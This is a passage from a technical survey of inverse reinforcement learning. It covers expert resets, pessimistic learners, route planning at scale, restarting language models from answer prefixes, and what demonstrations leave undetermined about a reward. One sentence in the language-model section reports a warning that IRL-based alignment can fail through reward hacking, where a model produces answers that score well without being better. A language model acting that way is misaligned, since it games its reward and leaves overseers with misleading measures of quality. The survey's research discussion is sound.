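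HyPE and HyPER scored highest, and their advantage was larger on the harder tasks. They also learned faster than FILTER, although their errors have the same worst-case dependence on T. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because FILTER uses only the expert's states, while their methods also use the expert's actions. If so, some of the saving comes from using more of the information in each demonstration rather than from searching a smaller region.

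Ren and colleagues also tested standard IRL with a penalty for departing from the expert's actions. They tried six penalty strengths and kept the best one for each robot, but this method still scored lower than HyPE and HyPER.

HyPER saves interaction but needs more computation than HyPE. On Ant and Hopper, it made 30 policy updates for every real step, while HyPE averaged one. Over a full run, that is roughly 4.5 million updates for HyPER and 1 million for HyPE, and HyPER also has to train its model. The extra computation is worthwhile for a physical robot, but less clearly so in a fast simulator.

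With five demonstrations instead of 64, HyPE still learned fastest among the IRL methods that do not learn a model, but HyPER did poorly. Ren and colleagues think five demonstrations are too few to learn an accurate model, and suggest adding recordings of other tasks or of unstructured play.

The measured saving also depends heavily on the baseline. The standard algorithm in these studies is an improved version of GAIL, with a different loss, a reinforcement learner that reuses old data, and more stable training. Ren and colleagues compared it on Humanoid with a popular implementation of the original GAIL, which was far behind after a million steps, averaged over 10 runs. Engineering can therefore save a lot of practice even when the policy search makes no use of the demonstrations. If the studies had compared FILTER or HyPE with the original GAIL, the measured savings would have included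 this one as well.

### What solved the large maze

For the large maze, both groups used an entire public dataset instead of a small set of demonstrations. Ren and colleagues list 999,000 transitions in their settings, about 16 times as many as they used for locomotion.

Swamy and colleagues reported that FILTER's maze scores were, to their knowledge, the highest for any algorithm without reward information. When Ren and colleagues ran FILTER on the same maze, it scored zero. They explain in a footnote that the earlier experiments had combined resets with hybrid training, which mixes expert and learner data, and that the original paper does not explicitly mention this. Swamy and colleagues present the mazes in their main text as a success for resets alone, but they state in an appendix that each batch of training data came, with equal probability, from the demonstrations or from the learner's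 own episodes.

The standard algorithm in the original maze experiment used the same mixture, so its comparison with FILTER still measures what resets add once expert data is present. The results from Ren and colleagues, averaged over five runs, supply the other combinations:

| Where practice starts | Trained on learner data only | Trained on learner and expert data |
|---|---|---|
| Usual start | Zero | Above zero, but below cloning |
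| Expert states | Zero | Above cloning |

Used alone, neither technique beat cloning. One possible reason is that an Ant placed near the goal still has to coordinate four legs to reach it, and the expert's actions show how. An Ant that has the expert's actions but always starts in the usual place may rarely get far enough to practise the later corridors.

HyPER also beat cloning, without resets in the real maze. It matched cloning after roughly a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed, but that saving is only relative to another IRL method. Cloning itself needed no interaction, so practising in this maze is justified only by the improvement beyond cloning.

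HyPER also relied on the large dataset to train its model before practice began. Ren and colleagues used 80,000 transitions. With samples of 10,000 or 25,000, some regions of the maze, including the bottom left corner, had almost no data, and a model could be wrong there. The demonstrations thus replaced some of the exploration the learner would otherwise have needed to map the maze.

The choice of reset states also matters. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues split the large-maze dataset into short recordings (under 500 steps) and long ones (500 steps or more). Over 10 runs, resetting to states from the short recordings worked about as well as resetting to states from the full dataset. With the long recordings, the learner failed to solve the maze. The short recordings were concentrated closer to the goals, which may have made them more useful for practice. A smaller, better-chosen set of demonstrations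 can therefore be preferable for resets.

### Pessimistic value estimates

Wu and colleagues counted training iterations until a policy had reached 90% of the expert's performance five times in a row, so a brief lucky score doesn't count.

They first tested adding expert transitions to the learner's data, without pessimism. With 16 demonstrations and five runs, the learner reached the target in 140, 299, 207 and 165 iterations on the four locomotion tasks. At 5,000 steps per iteration, that is between 0.7 and 1.5 million steps. Without the expert transitions, the learner had not reached the target after 200, 331, 438 and 284 iterations, so adding them reduced the search, but the full size of the reduction is unknown.

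The main experiment used the stronger of these methods as its baseline and replaced its reinforcement learner, SAC, with four pessimistic algorithms from offline reinforcement learning. CQL lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data. IQL estimates values using only recorded actions. AWAC copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those that seem better. LB-SAC uses several value functions. With about 64 demonstrations and three or four runs, the average numbers of iterations were:

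| Algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (baseline) | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

Pessimism reduced the average number of iterations in 14 of the 16 comparisons. On Ant, the baseline needed 113 iterations, CQL needed 52, and IQL and AWAC needed 16. Both exceptions were on HalfCheetah, where IQL took about twice as many iterations as the baseline and LB-SAC took 150. IQL also had the largest saving overall, on Walker, so the choice of algorithm and task matters at least as much as the decision to be pessimistic. A few differences are too small to interpret. On Hopper, for example, AWAC's average of 141 had a standard error of 51.

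The largest savings may come mostly from copying the demonstrations. Wu and colleagues did not report adding random disturbances to these runs, and the other studies found that cloning already matches the expert on such tasks with this many demonstrations. IQL and AWAC both train their policies by a weighted form of cloning. If a policy reached the target in six iterations mostly by copying, the experiment shows how much unnecessary search the baseline did rather than how much search the task required.

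Tuning could also explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues adjusted the learning rates of the pessimistic algorithms for each task until training converged, but they list the same rates for the baseline on every task. The iterations in the table do not include the practice spent on tuning.

Two other tests, with five runs each, give better evidence that pessimism reduces exploration without losing the benefits of practice. In a small maze, CQL reached 97% of the expert's performance, cloning reached 74%, and the baseline, which had the same expert data but no pessimism, reached 21%. On HalfCheetah, with a 1% chance at each step that a random action replaced the learner's, CQL reached 107%, the baseline 100% and cloning 78%. Practice mattered on HalfCheetah, but pessimism made little difference to the best score.

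Wu and colleagues also asked whether algorithms that are fast at offline reinforcement learning, where the reward is given, are also fast inside IRL. Across the 16 combinations of algorithm and task, the correlation between the two speeds was 0.61, so a linear relationship would explain about 37% of the variation. Offline speed is therefore some help in choosing an algorithm for IRL, but a poor substitute for testing the algorithm there.

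### When the learner has to take another route

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested GUITAR, which can start practice from recordings of other policies, on learners that could not do what the expert did.

In one test, the expert reached the goal of a small maze through the top corridor, but a block in the learner's maze left only the bottom corridor open. Of the methods that practised in the environment, only GUITAR solved this task. Standard IRL failed, as did FILTER, which reset the learner to the top corridor. The results cover 10 runs, with 100,000 recorded steps from the expert and another 100,000 to supply starting states.

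The additional recordings came from a policy that had already learned, through reinforcement learning on the learner's own maze, to reach the goal through the bottom corridor. In all the main tests, the extra data came from the best policy the learner could carry out, which would not normally be available. The tests therefore show how much good starting states can help, but not how easy they are to obtain.

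The maze test also depended on the decision by Espinosa-Dice and colleagues to base the reward only on the Ant's horizontal position. They did this because the expert and the learner had to use different corridors but finish at the same end. If the reward had included vertical position, it could have penalised the learner for using the only open corridor. The researchers already knew that the choice of corridor was unimportant, which the demonstrations did not reveal, and built this knowledge into the set of possible rewards.

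In a second maze test, each episode ended after 50 steps, so the learner could never reach the second half of the expert's route. GUITAR practised only from states in the first corridor and learned faster than FILTER, which also practised from states beyond the learner's reach. The difference was smaller than in the blocked maze.

In a third test, the researchers changed the learner's body. They made the segments of the Ant's legs 38% larger, enlarged several parts of the Humanoid by between 29% and 50%, and shifted the ranges of some joints. Resetting the learner to states from a policy trained on the new body made learning faster than with standard IRL over five runs. Cloning did poorly, even with 100,000 recorded steps from the expert, because the same actions had different effects on the new body.

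An appendix reports tests with weaker data and no ability to reset the simulator. The learner had only 50 recorded expert steps for Ant, 100 for Humanoid and 600 for Hopper, each less than one complete episode. The extra recordings came from the expert with random actions mixed in 25% of the time for Ant and 5% for the other two. To imitate a reset, the researchers trained a clone on the recordings, ran it for a random number of steps and then let the learner take over.

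The benefit depended on the quality of the clone. Where the extra data produced a better clone, IRL also improved. On Humanoid the clone was poor, and starting from the states it reached gave no visible benefit. This limits the method when resets are impossible, because practice is most needed on tasks that are hard to clone. The clone also acts in the real environment, so an imitated reset to the middle of a 1,000-step episode takes about 500 steps before practice begins.

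These weaker recordings still came from an expert with the same body as the learner. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues did not test the case that motivates their method in practice, where the learner cannot copy the expert and has only mediocre recordings from a similar robot.

### Route planning, where computation is the cost

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, the demonstrators are human drivers and the learner already has a map, so the obstacle is the computation needed to plan for each reward update.

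Maximum-entropy IRL predicts noisy human behaviour well but requires a lot of computation at this scale. A planner that finds only the best route requires much less, but is less robust when drivers don't take that route. Barnes and colleagues combined the two in an algorithm called RHIP. From each point on a driver's recorded route, RHIP uses the maximum-entropy method for a set number of steps and then assumes that the driver takes the best remaining route. This limits the detailed planning to the area around the recorded route.

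Setting the number of detailed steps to zero, one or infinity gives three older IRL algorithms, apart from minor differences. Barnes and colleagues compared them in a smaller set of cities, using the same type of reward model. The table shows how often the predicted route exactly matched the one taken:

| Detailed planning steps | Car trips | Two-wheeler trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 52.2% |
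| One | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| RHIP | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Unlimited | 50.1% | 54.9% |

A single step of detailed planning produced most of the improvement for cars. Unlimited planning was no better than RHIP, so RHIP could save computation without losing accuracy. RHIP loosely resembles searching near an expert, but it still needs the faster planner to find a route from every point to the destination.

They also sped up the detailed planning. The usual calculation starts at the destination and spreads outwards, so it needs at least as many steps as the longest of the network's shortest paths. Their version starts closer to the final answer, using the value of the best route from every segment, which a standard route finder can supply. In addition, they merged segments that have only one exit and trained separate reward models for different regions in parallel.

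The final system improved exact route matches over the hand-tuned planner by a relative 24.1% for two-wheelers, in the regions with data, and 15.9% for cars worldwide. This is a stronger test of the inferred reward than the robot studies, because the system uses the same reward for routes to new destinations. But it measures only agreement with what drivers do on the existing road network.

Barnes and colleagues describe using expert states to reduce exploration as complementary to their work. Their results therefore show that IRL can work at a very large scale when the transitions are known, but not that expert resets make this possible.

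### Restarting a language model partway through an answer

Language models make resets easy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the end. So the transitions are known exactly, and anyone can restart the model from the middle of an answer by giving it the first part.

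Language-model researchers call behavioural cloning "supervised fine-tuning". The model learns to predict each token of a written answer from the text before it. Its errors can compound, like those of a robot trained the same way. The model can practise by generating complete answers, which takes computation but carries no physical risk.

Exploration can still be difficult, because the reward usually comes only at the end of the answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Knowing the transitions does not show which sequences are good, because a reward model scores an answer only after the language model has written it. If the first 15 tokens come from a human answer, about 3 × 10²³ endings remain. A trained model assigns most of these a very low probability, so it never has to search them evenly, but a good beginning can still make a good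 ending easier to find.

*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang et al., 2024) applies this idea by having a language model practise from prefixes of human-written answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually infers a reward from people's comparisons between answers. The prefixes help the search for a policy, while the information about the reward comes from other data. GUITAR also separates the data that determine the reward from the data that supply starting states.

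Sun and van der Schaar instead infer the reward from demonstrations. Repeatedly training a reward model and a language model against each other is unstable and takes a lot of computation, so their method avoids it. They report strong performance on public datasets for training helpful and harmless assistants. They also warn that a straightforward version can fail through reward hacking, in which the language model produces answers that score well without being better.

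Ren and colleagues point out another advantage of language. Methods that infer rewards from Q-values are sensitive to differences in transitions, but in text generation, adding a token always has the same effect. These methods can therefore work well there without a separate reward model.

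## What demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward

A learner can match the expert even when it has inferred the wrong reward, as it did in the three-row grid. To find out how wrong an inferred reward can be, researchers study the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal.

### Two definitions of the feasible set

*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) compares two definitions. Both assume a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step.

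Metelli and colleagues proposed the older definition in 2021. It requires the expert's action to be optimal in every state, including states that the expert never reaches:

Q^E(s, π_E(s)) ≥ Q^E(s, a) for every state s, step and action a,

where Q^E(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following the expert's policy afterwards. Call this the every-state set.

Lazzati and colleagues require only that no policy earns more than the expert from the usual starting states:

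J(π_E, r) = max over π of J(π, r).

We call this the start-state set. It contains the every-state set, and the two are equal if the expert reaches every state at every step.

Their Theorem 3.1 explains why the start-state set does not depend on what the expert would do outside the expert support. Let π̄ be any policy that copies the expert inside the support and does anything at all outside it. A reward belongs to the start-state set exactly when, for every such π̄,

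Q^π̄(s, π_E(s)) ≥ Q^π̄(s, a) for every action a, in every state s that the expert reaches.

A policy that copies the expert inside the support never leaves it, so it earns the same return as the expert whatever it would have done elsewhere. The reward outside the support still matters because action a may lead there. The inequality has to hold even if π̄ then acts to maximize its return, so no deviation can earn a higher return than following the expert.

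### A blocked path

Suppose the expert starts at a fork. Going left gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going right gives no immediate reward and leads to two doors, with rewards R1 and R2. The expert always goes left.

A pair (R1, R2) belongs to the start-state set if neither value is above 1. The pairs (0.9, −100) and (−100, 0.9) therefore both belong, and a learner trained on either one will copy the expert perfectly. If someone then blocks the left path, the learner will go through the first door if it was trained on the first pair and through the second door if it was trained on the second. A learner trained on the wrong pair gets −100 instead of 0.9, a loss of 100.9.

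The every-state set would rule out one of the two pairs, but only for someone who knew which door the expert would choose. The demonstrations don't show this because the expert never reaches the doors.

The figure of 100.9 is arbitrary, since −1,000,000 would fit the demonstrations just as well as −100 does. Metelli and colleagues kept rewards between 0 and 1. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then both fit, and a wrong guess loses the learner 1, the most it could have earned.

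The fork shows that demonstrations put an upper limit on rewards off the expert's path, in places the expert could have reached. If a door gave a reward of 2, going left would have been a mistake. The limit applies to the total reward for the detour, so if turning right carried a penalty of 5, a door could give up to 6. The limit is also looser for places that are harder to reach. If turning right led to the doors only once in 100 attempts and otherwise gave no reward, a door could give up to 100.

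Demonstrations set no lower limit on the reward of an option the expert avoids, because the expert avoids a slightly worse option as consistently as a disastrous one. They set no limit in either direction on the reward of a state the expert could not have reached. If no sequence of actions leads into a locked room, the reward for being there could be a million or minus a million, and the expert's choices would still be optimal.

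### When the learner does not know what other actions do

So far, the learner has known where the right turn leads. But recordings show only the actions someone took, so even an unlimited number of recordings may not show the effects of other actions. The start-state set depends on those effects, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that it can't be learned from data that omit some of them.

The start-state set lies between two sets that can be learned. The inner set is the largest learnable set that fits inside it, and contains the rewards under which the expert is optimal whatever the unrecorded actions do. The outer set is the smallest learnable set that surrounds it, and contains the rewards under which the expert is optimal for at least one possibility of what those actions do.

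At the fork, suppose the only recordings show the expert going left. The learner knows that the doors and the locked room exist, but not how to reach them. If left pays 1 and the right turn itself pays 0, the limits are:

| Set | Reward behind each door | Reward in the locked room |
|---|---|---|
| Inner set | At most 1 | At most 1 |
| Start-state set | At most 1 | No limit |
| Outer set | No limit | No limit |

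The learner doesn't know whether the right turn leads to the locked room or nowhere. The inner set strictly limits the reward in that room because the turn might lead there, while the outer set allows any reward there because it might not.

The learner also has to allow for sampling error when recordings are limited. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm PIRLO shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one, so that with high probability the start-state set still lies between them. It can then classify any proposed reward as feasible, infeasible or undecided, using a number of recordings that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They suggest using PIRLO to check the rewards that other IRL algorithms produce, and they tried it on highway driving data.

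The negative result applies when the data come only from a deterministic expert. In that case, every reward in the inner set is at least as high for the expert's action, at that step, as for any other action in the same state. This is because an untried action might lead exactly where the expert's action leads, and if it also had a higher immediate reward, the expert would have chosen wrongly.

The inner set excludes many reasonable goals. Suppose that turning right gives an immediate reward of 2, but either door after that gives −5. The expert is right to go left, yet this reward is not in the inner set, because the learner can't rule out that the episode ends right after the reward of 2. A learner that accepts only guaranteed rewards therefore can't describe an expert who gives up an immediate gain to avoid a later loss. Lazzati and colleagues say that this brings IRL closer to behavioural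 cloning and its limitations.

Information about other actions solves this problem. If the learner knows where a rejected action leads, and this differs from where the expert's action leads, the inner set again includes rewards that are higher for the rejected action at that step. The learner could get this information without the expert, by turning right itself and finding the doors. Such exploration narrows the gap between the inner and outer sets, but even a learner that knew where every action leads wouldn't know which door the expert prefers.

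### Rewards that win the game without fitting the expert

The reward player in the matching game doesn't have to propose feasible rewards. The expert must outscore the learner under a proposed reward but, as Ren and colleagues point out, need not be optimal under it.

They illustrate this with a four-leaf version of the tree in which each reward function is 1 at the expert's leaf, 1 at one other leaf, and 0 elsewhere. They say the expert is not optimal under any of these reward functions, but with the values they state, it ties for the best. The example works if the value at the other leaf is raised to 2. A learner that ends at a leaf with zero reward then gets 1 less than the expert, so the reward player can use this reward function, even though the expert gets 1 less than the best policy.

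Standard IRL has a safeguard against this. Suppose the learner finds the best policy for every proposed reward, and let f̄ be the average of the N proposals. Ren and colleagues assume that F is convex and contains the negative of each of its rewards, so f̄ and the zero reward both belong to F. Then

max over π of J(π, f̄) − J(π_E, f̄) ≤ T × Reg_f(N)/N.

The learner earned the best return under each proposed reward, so its average return is at least the best possible return under the average reward, f̄. It can't have beaten the expert by more than T × Reg_f(N)/N per round on average, since the reward player would then have done better by proposing a reward of zero every time. The expert therefore becomes nearly optimal under f̄ as the number of rounds grows.

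A learner that only competes with the expert loses this safeguard. In the earlier grid example, the reward favoured the top row while the learner stayed in the centre like the expert. If the reward player proposes that reward in every round, both players still meet their conditions, because no other reward would have separated the learner from the expert. The learner matches the expert perfectly, but the final reward is not feasible, since a policy that moves up earns more than the expert.

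Reducing the search can therefore leave the learner with a final reward that isn't a plausible account of the expert's goal, even if the learner matches the expert's performance. Passing the feasibility test would not be strong evidence that the reward is plausible, since a reward of zero everywhere also passes.

### Potential shaping

Some rewards remain indistinguishable even if the learner knows what the expert would do in every state. One way to construct them is potential shaping. Give each state a number h(s), called its potential, then pay the learner this amount for entering the state and charge it the same amount for leaving:

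r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state and the potential is zero once the episode ends. Over an episode, the payments and charges cancel on average, except for the charge for leaving the starting state, which no policy can avoid. Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In problems that discount later rewards, the payment for entering a state is discounted too.

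Suppose the doors in the fork example have a potential of 5. Turning right now gives a reward of 5, and each door gives 5 less than before, so nobody's choices change. Now suppose the right turn is rerouted so that the episode ends before the doors. Under the original reward, turning left is still better, by 1 to 0. But the shaped reward still gives 5 for turning right, and the learner no longer reaches the doors, where that 5 would be subtracted. A learner trained on the shaped reward therefore turns right and earns nothing under the original reward.

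Rawat and Rust note that shaping is guaranteed to preserve behaviour only under the original transitions. It can fail under new ones because the reward table stores E[h(s′)], the expected potential of the next state, computed with the original transitions. If the learner instead received the potential of the state it actually entered, the shaping terms would cancel in any environment. But an IRL algorithm infers only the totals in the table, and it can't separate the potential from the preference.

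### Experts who choose with some noise

A deterministic expert reveals only which action is best. The expert in maximum-entropy IRL is instead noisily rational, and gives every action some probability:

π_E(a | s) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

where Q includes the bonus for later randomness and the temperature λ determines how noisy the choices are.

Such an expert sometimes turns right at the fork. Suppose the first door gives a reward of 0.9 and the second gives −100. If λ is 1, the expert turns right 47.5% of the time and then almost always takes the first door, so a few demonstrations are enough to rule out the possibility that the rewards are swapped. If λ is 0.01, the expert turns right only about once in 22,000 episodes. Demonstrations provide information about the doors only when the expert leaves the best route, and a highly skilled expert seldom does.

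If the expert's policy is known exactly, the remaining ambiguity has a simple form. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch described it in 2021. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write the compatible rewards as

R_f(s, a) = f(s) + λ log π_E(a | s) − γ E[f(s′)],

where γ is the discount factor and f can be any function of the state, apart from technical conditions. Changing f is potential shaping with the sign reversed, so in this model the policy determines the reward up to shaping.

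Setting f to zero leaves λ log π_E(a | s), the logarithm of a cloned policy, which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. It fits the behaviour perfectly, but it includes everything the expert expects to gain later in the immediate reward for each action, so it is a poor guide if the consequences of actions change.

With S states and A actions, there are S × A rewards to find. The policy provides only S × (A − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so one number per state is left undetermined. Economists often supply it by assuming they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, for example that doing nothing has a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If the anchors are wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly but mispredict behaviour under new conditions.

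Belomestny and colleagues choose the f that minimizes the average squared reward over the expert's visitation distribution, which always gives a single answer. For example, suppose there is one state, λ is 1, and the expert chooses action A three-quarters of the time and action B one-quarter. The method returns rewards of about 0.27 and −0.82, but the true rewards could equally be 11.1 and 10, since only the difference of 1.1 affects the choice. Belomestny and colleagues state that they are selecting a representative of the compatible rewards, not removing the ambiguity. Their results bound the distance between the estimate and that representative, which may be far from the expert's true reward.

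They also weight errors by how often the expert takes each action in each state. If the expert takes a particular action in a particular state once in 22,000 steps, an error of 100 in the reward for that action adds only about 0.45 to the average squared error. This weighting is reasonable for predicting the expert's usual behaviour, but a serious mistake about the doors would barely change the average. Lazzati and colleagues instead use a distance that adds the largest error outside the recorded data, because a policy trained on the reward might go there.

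*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the identification result to continuous states and actions. Two rewards lead a noisily rational expert to produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping, changes in places that trajectories never reach, or both. With finitely many states and actions, such an expert has some chance of taking every available action, so the only places it never reaches are those that no policy can reach, like the locked room.

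The paper also studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If the features identify the weights, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This error measure counts changes in the weights more heavily when they strongly affect behaviour. The result depends on the condition that the features identify the weights. In route planning, for example, "kilometres closer to the destination" adds up to the same total on every completed route between two points, so no number of trips along such routes would reveal how much drivers value it. Leaving that feature out makes the other weights easier to identify, but that decision comes from the designer rather than the demonstrations.

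Demonstrations in a second environment can distinguish between rewards that produce the same behavior in the first. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved that rewards are identifiable up to a constant if the expert acts in two environments with sufficiently different transitions. At the rerouted fork, with λ at 1, an expert with the original reward turns right 27% of the time, and one with the shaped reward does so 98% of the time. Watching the expert there would therefore show which of the two rewards it has.

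All of this takes the noise model as given. Doubling both the temperature and every reward leaves the expert's choice probabilities unchanged, so the observer has to choose a scale. Demonstrations also may not reveal why choices are noisy. Economists usually assume that people respond sensibly to circumstances the observer can't see, while the IRL literature gives the expert a direct preference for randomness. Rawat and Rust show that both assumptions can lead to the same choice probabilities, but they doubt that people have such a preference.

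### Demonstrators who make mistakes

People also make systematic mistakes, which can be both serious and frequent, and this makes their rewards harder to infer. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, a rule that turns rewards into actions. They showed that for any reward, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. The expert at the fork might value the left path and plan well, or hate the left path and always choose the worst option.

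Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation of the demonstrations isn't enough to identify the reward, because some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any that fit. For instance, reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little complexity and leaves the behaviour unchanged. The learner therefore needs assumptions about how the demonstrator makes mistakes, and the demonstrations can't supply all of them.

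Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make a minimal assumption of this kind. Each demonstrator has a declared limit, ε, on how far their return might fall short of the best possible. A reward is feasible if, under that reward, every demonstrator stays within their limit. This doesn't require a model of why demonstrators make mistakes.

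Allowing for mistakes weakens the conclusions we can draw from a single demonstrator. If the person who goes left at the fork might get up to 0.5 less than the best possible reward, the doors could give as much as 1.5. A second imperfect demonstrator can strengthen the conclusions. Suppose someone else turns right, takes the first door, and is known to get at most 0.1 less than the best possible reward. Since going left gives 1, the first door must give at least 0.9. That rules out the pair (−100, 0.9) and solves the blocked-path problem. If the declared limit were 200 instead of 0.1, the same demonstration would rule out neither pair.

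Kim and colleagues show that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set, and they give a condition under which the set must shrink. In their setting, rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 over all combinations of state and action. Suppose the existing demonstrators have covered 50 combinations, and a new one spends 20% of the time on others. One feasible reward assigns 0.02 to each of the 50 and 0 to the rest. Under it, the existing demonstrators average the maximum of 0.02 per step, and the new one averages 0.016. If the new demonstrator's declared limit on falling short of the maximum is below 0.004, this reward is no longer feasible. A demonstrator who visits new combinations therefore narrows the feasible set most when this limit is tight.

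If the demonstrators are varied enough, they can rule out every reward under which the truly optimal policy would do badly, even if none of them is close to optimal. For each such reward, some demonstrator must be close to its limit on how far it falls behind the optimal policy under a correct reward, and exceed that limit under the wrong one. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which the error bound for the feasible-set method is arbitrarily small but two common alternatives still have substantial error. These alternatives are a maximum-entropy model with a separate noise level for each demonstrator and a method based on rankings.

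Even with these guarantees, the set still contains uninformative rewards. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every demonstrator optimal, so no demonstration can exclude it. Kim and colleagues therefore need additional criteria to choose a useful reward. The guarantees also depend on the declared limits being correct. If a demonstrator is worse than declared, the method may discard the true reward.

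## How much exploration it takes to pin the reward down

A learner can match the expert without understanding most of the environment, but to work out which rewards fit the expert's behaviour, it needs to know where the actions the expert rejected would have led. In the 20-step binary tree, practising backwards from the expert's states took 420 interactions, whereas learning the tree's transitions means trying each of its 2,097,150 branches at least once.

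Even with a complete map of the environment, the learner can only determine the feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. Identifying the reward therefore requires both exploration to estimate this set and further demonstrations to narrow it down.

### Learning the transitions with a simulator

*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) splits the error in an estimated feasible set into two parts, one from mistakes about which actions the expert takes and one from mistakes about where actions lead. If the expert is deterministic, the first part disappears once the learner has seen the expert act in every state. The second shrinks gradually, because the learner has to estimate probabilities from repeated trials.

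They gave the learner a simulator that answers any request (a generative model) and had it try every action equally often in every state. Their problems discount later rewards by a factor γ per step instead of ending after T steps. The number of samples needed is at most on the order of

γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ′)²(1 − γ)²ε²),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R is the largest possible reward, ε is the allowed error, and γ′ is the discount factor in the environment where the learner will use the reward. Halving the allowed error quadruples the cost. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to planning about 100 steps ahead, and if both environments have it, the discount terms in the denominator multiply the cost by 100 million.

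This guarantee covers one chosen reward at a time. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked for the whole set at once. Every feasible reward must lie within ε of some estimated one, and the reverse, for every state, action and step. They proved that in the worst case any algorithm that achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ needs an expected number of samples of at least

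(1/1024) × (T³SA/ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5).

The factor SA comes from having to test each action in each state. One factor of T allows for transitions that differ from step to step, and disappears if they stay the same. The remaining T² arises because a wrong transition probability can affect up to T later rewards, and reducing an error by a factor of T takes T² times as many samples. The last bracket contains a second factor of S because a learner that must be right about every possible reward needs the probability of each next state, rather than just the average value of the next state, which is enough when there is a single known reward.

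Trying everything equally often is enough if the number of samples reaches

(8T³SA/ε²) × (log(SAT/δ) + (S − 1)C),

where C is a logarithmic factor. With 20 steps, rewards between −1 and 1, an allowed error of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the two bounds are:

| States | Actions | Samples needed in the worst case | Samples that are always enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.7 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 10 | 3.4 × 10⁵ | 9.2 × 10¹⁰ |
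| 100 | 5 | 8.7 × 10⁶ | 3.9 × 10¹² |
| 1,000 | 5 | 7.9 × 10⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |

Doubling the number of actions roughly doubles the exploration required, while having ten times as many states multiplies it by between 50 and 90. The bounds grow at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, but in the first row they differ by a factor of about 270,000, so they are a poor guide to how much exploration a particular problem would need. Both bounds assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy.

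Restricting the possible rewards can make the estimate more fragile. Suppose the expert's action leads to a good state slightly more than half the time and otherwise to a bad one, while the alternative leads to each equally often. If the learner estimates the first probability at just below one half, it will conclude that the bad state is worth at least as much as the good one. Metelli and colleagues show that in such cases, when rewards depend only on the state, the error in the feasible set can stay at 1 or more however small the error in the estimated transitions.

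### Exploring without a simulator

A robot can't jump to an arbitrary state to test an action there. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022), the learner starts every episode in the usual place, has to travel to the states it wants to learn about, and asks the expert what to do in each state it reaches. The algorithm, AceIRL, repeats three steps:

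1. Calculate how wrong the reward could still be for each state, action and step. This uncertainty falls roughly with the square root of the number of visits.
2. Find an exploration policy that should leave as little uncertainty as possible after the next batch of episodes, counting only uncertainty that affects policies that might still be optimal.
3. Run that policy, record the transitions and the expert's answers, and update the estimates.

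AceIRL visits states whose estimates are uncertain, whether or not the expert would go there. It needs at most on the order of T⁵R²SA/ε² samples. Uniform sampling with a generative model has the same bound under the same accuracy requirement, so lacking a simulator does not change how fast the worst-case bound grows.

In experiments, learning without a simulator took more samples. One test environment had four paths with randomly chosen transition probabilities, only one of which led to a reward. AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to find a reasonable policy, compared with 17,800 for random exploration and 1,900 for uniform sampling with a simulator. A simpler version of AceIRL, which explored whatever was most uncertain at the time, needed 24,200, more than random exploration. These are averages over 50 runs, with the exploration policy updated every 50 episodes. When AceIRL updated its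 policy only every 200 episodes, it needed 16,200 samples. In a small gridworld, it had no advantage over random exploration. The experiments evaluated the learner's final policy in the same environment, which is a weaker test than checking the whole set of rewards.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, object to the way Lindner and colleagues measure accuracy. Their own measure compares the returns that policies would earn. They construct pairs of problems that are identical by Lindner and colleagues' measure but whose rewards differ by 1 under theirs. Their algorithm first explores without any reward to collect data on every part of the environment that some policy can reach. It then estimates the rewards and subtracts a penalty wherever data are scarce. It needs on the order of T⁴S²A/ε² episodes to estimate the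 full set of rewards, and they prove a lower bound of T³SA × min(S, A)/ε².

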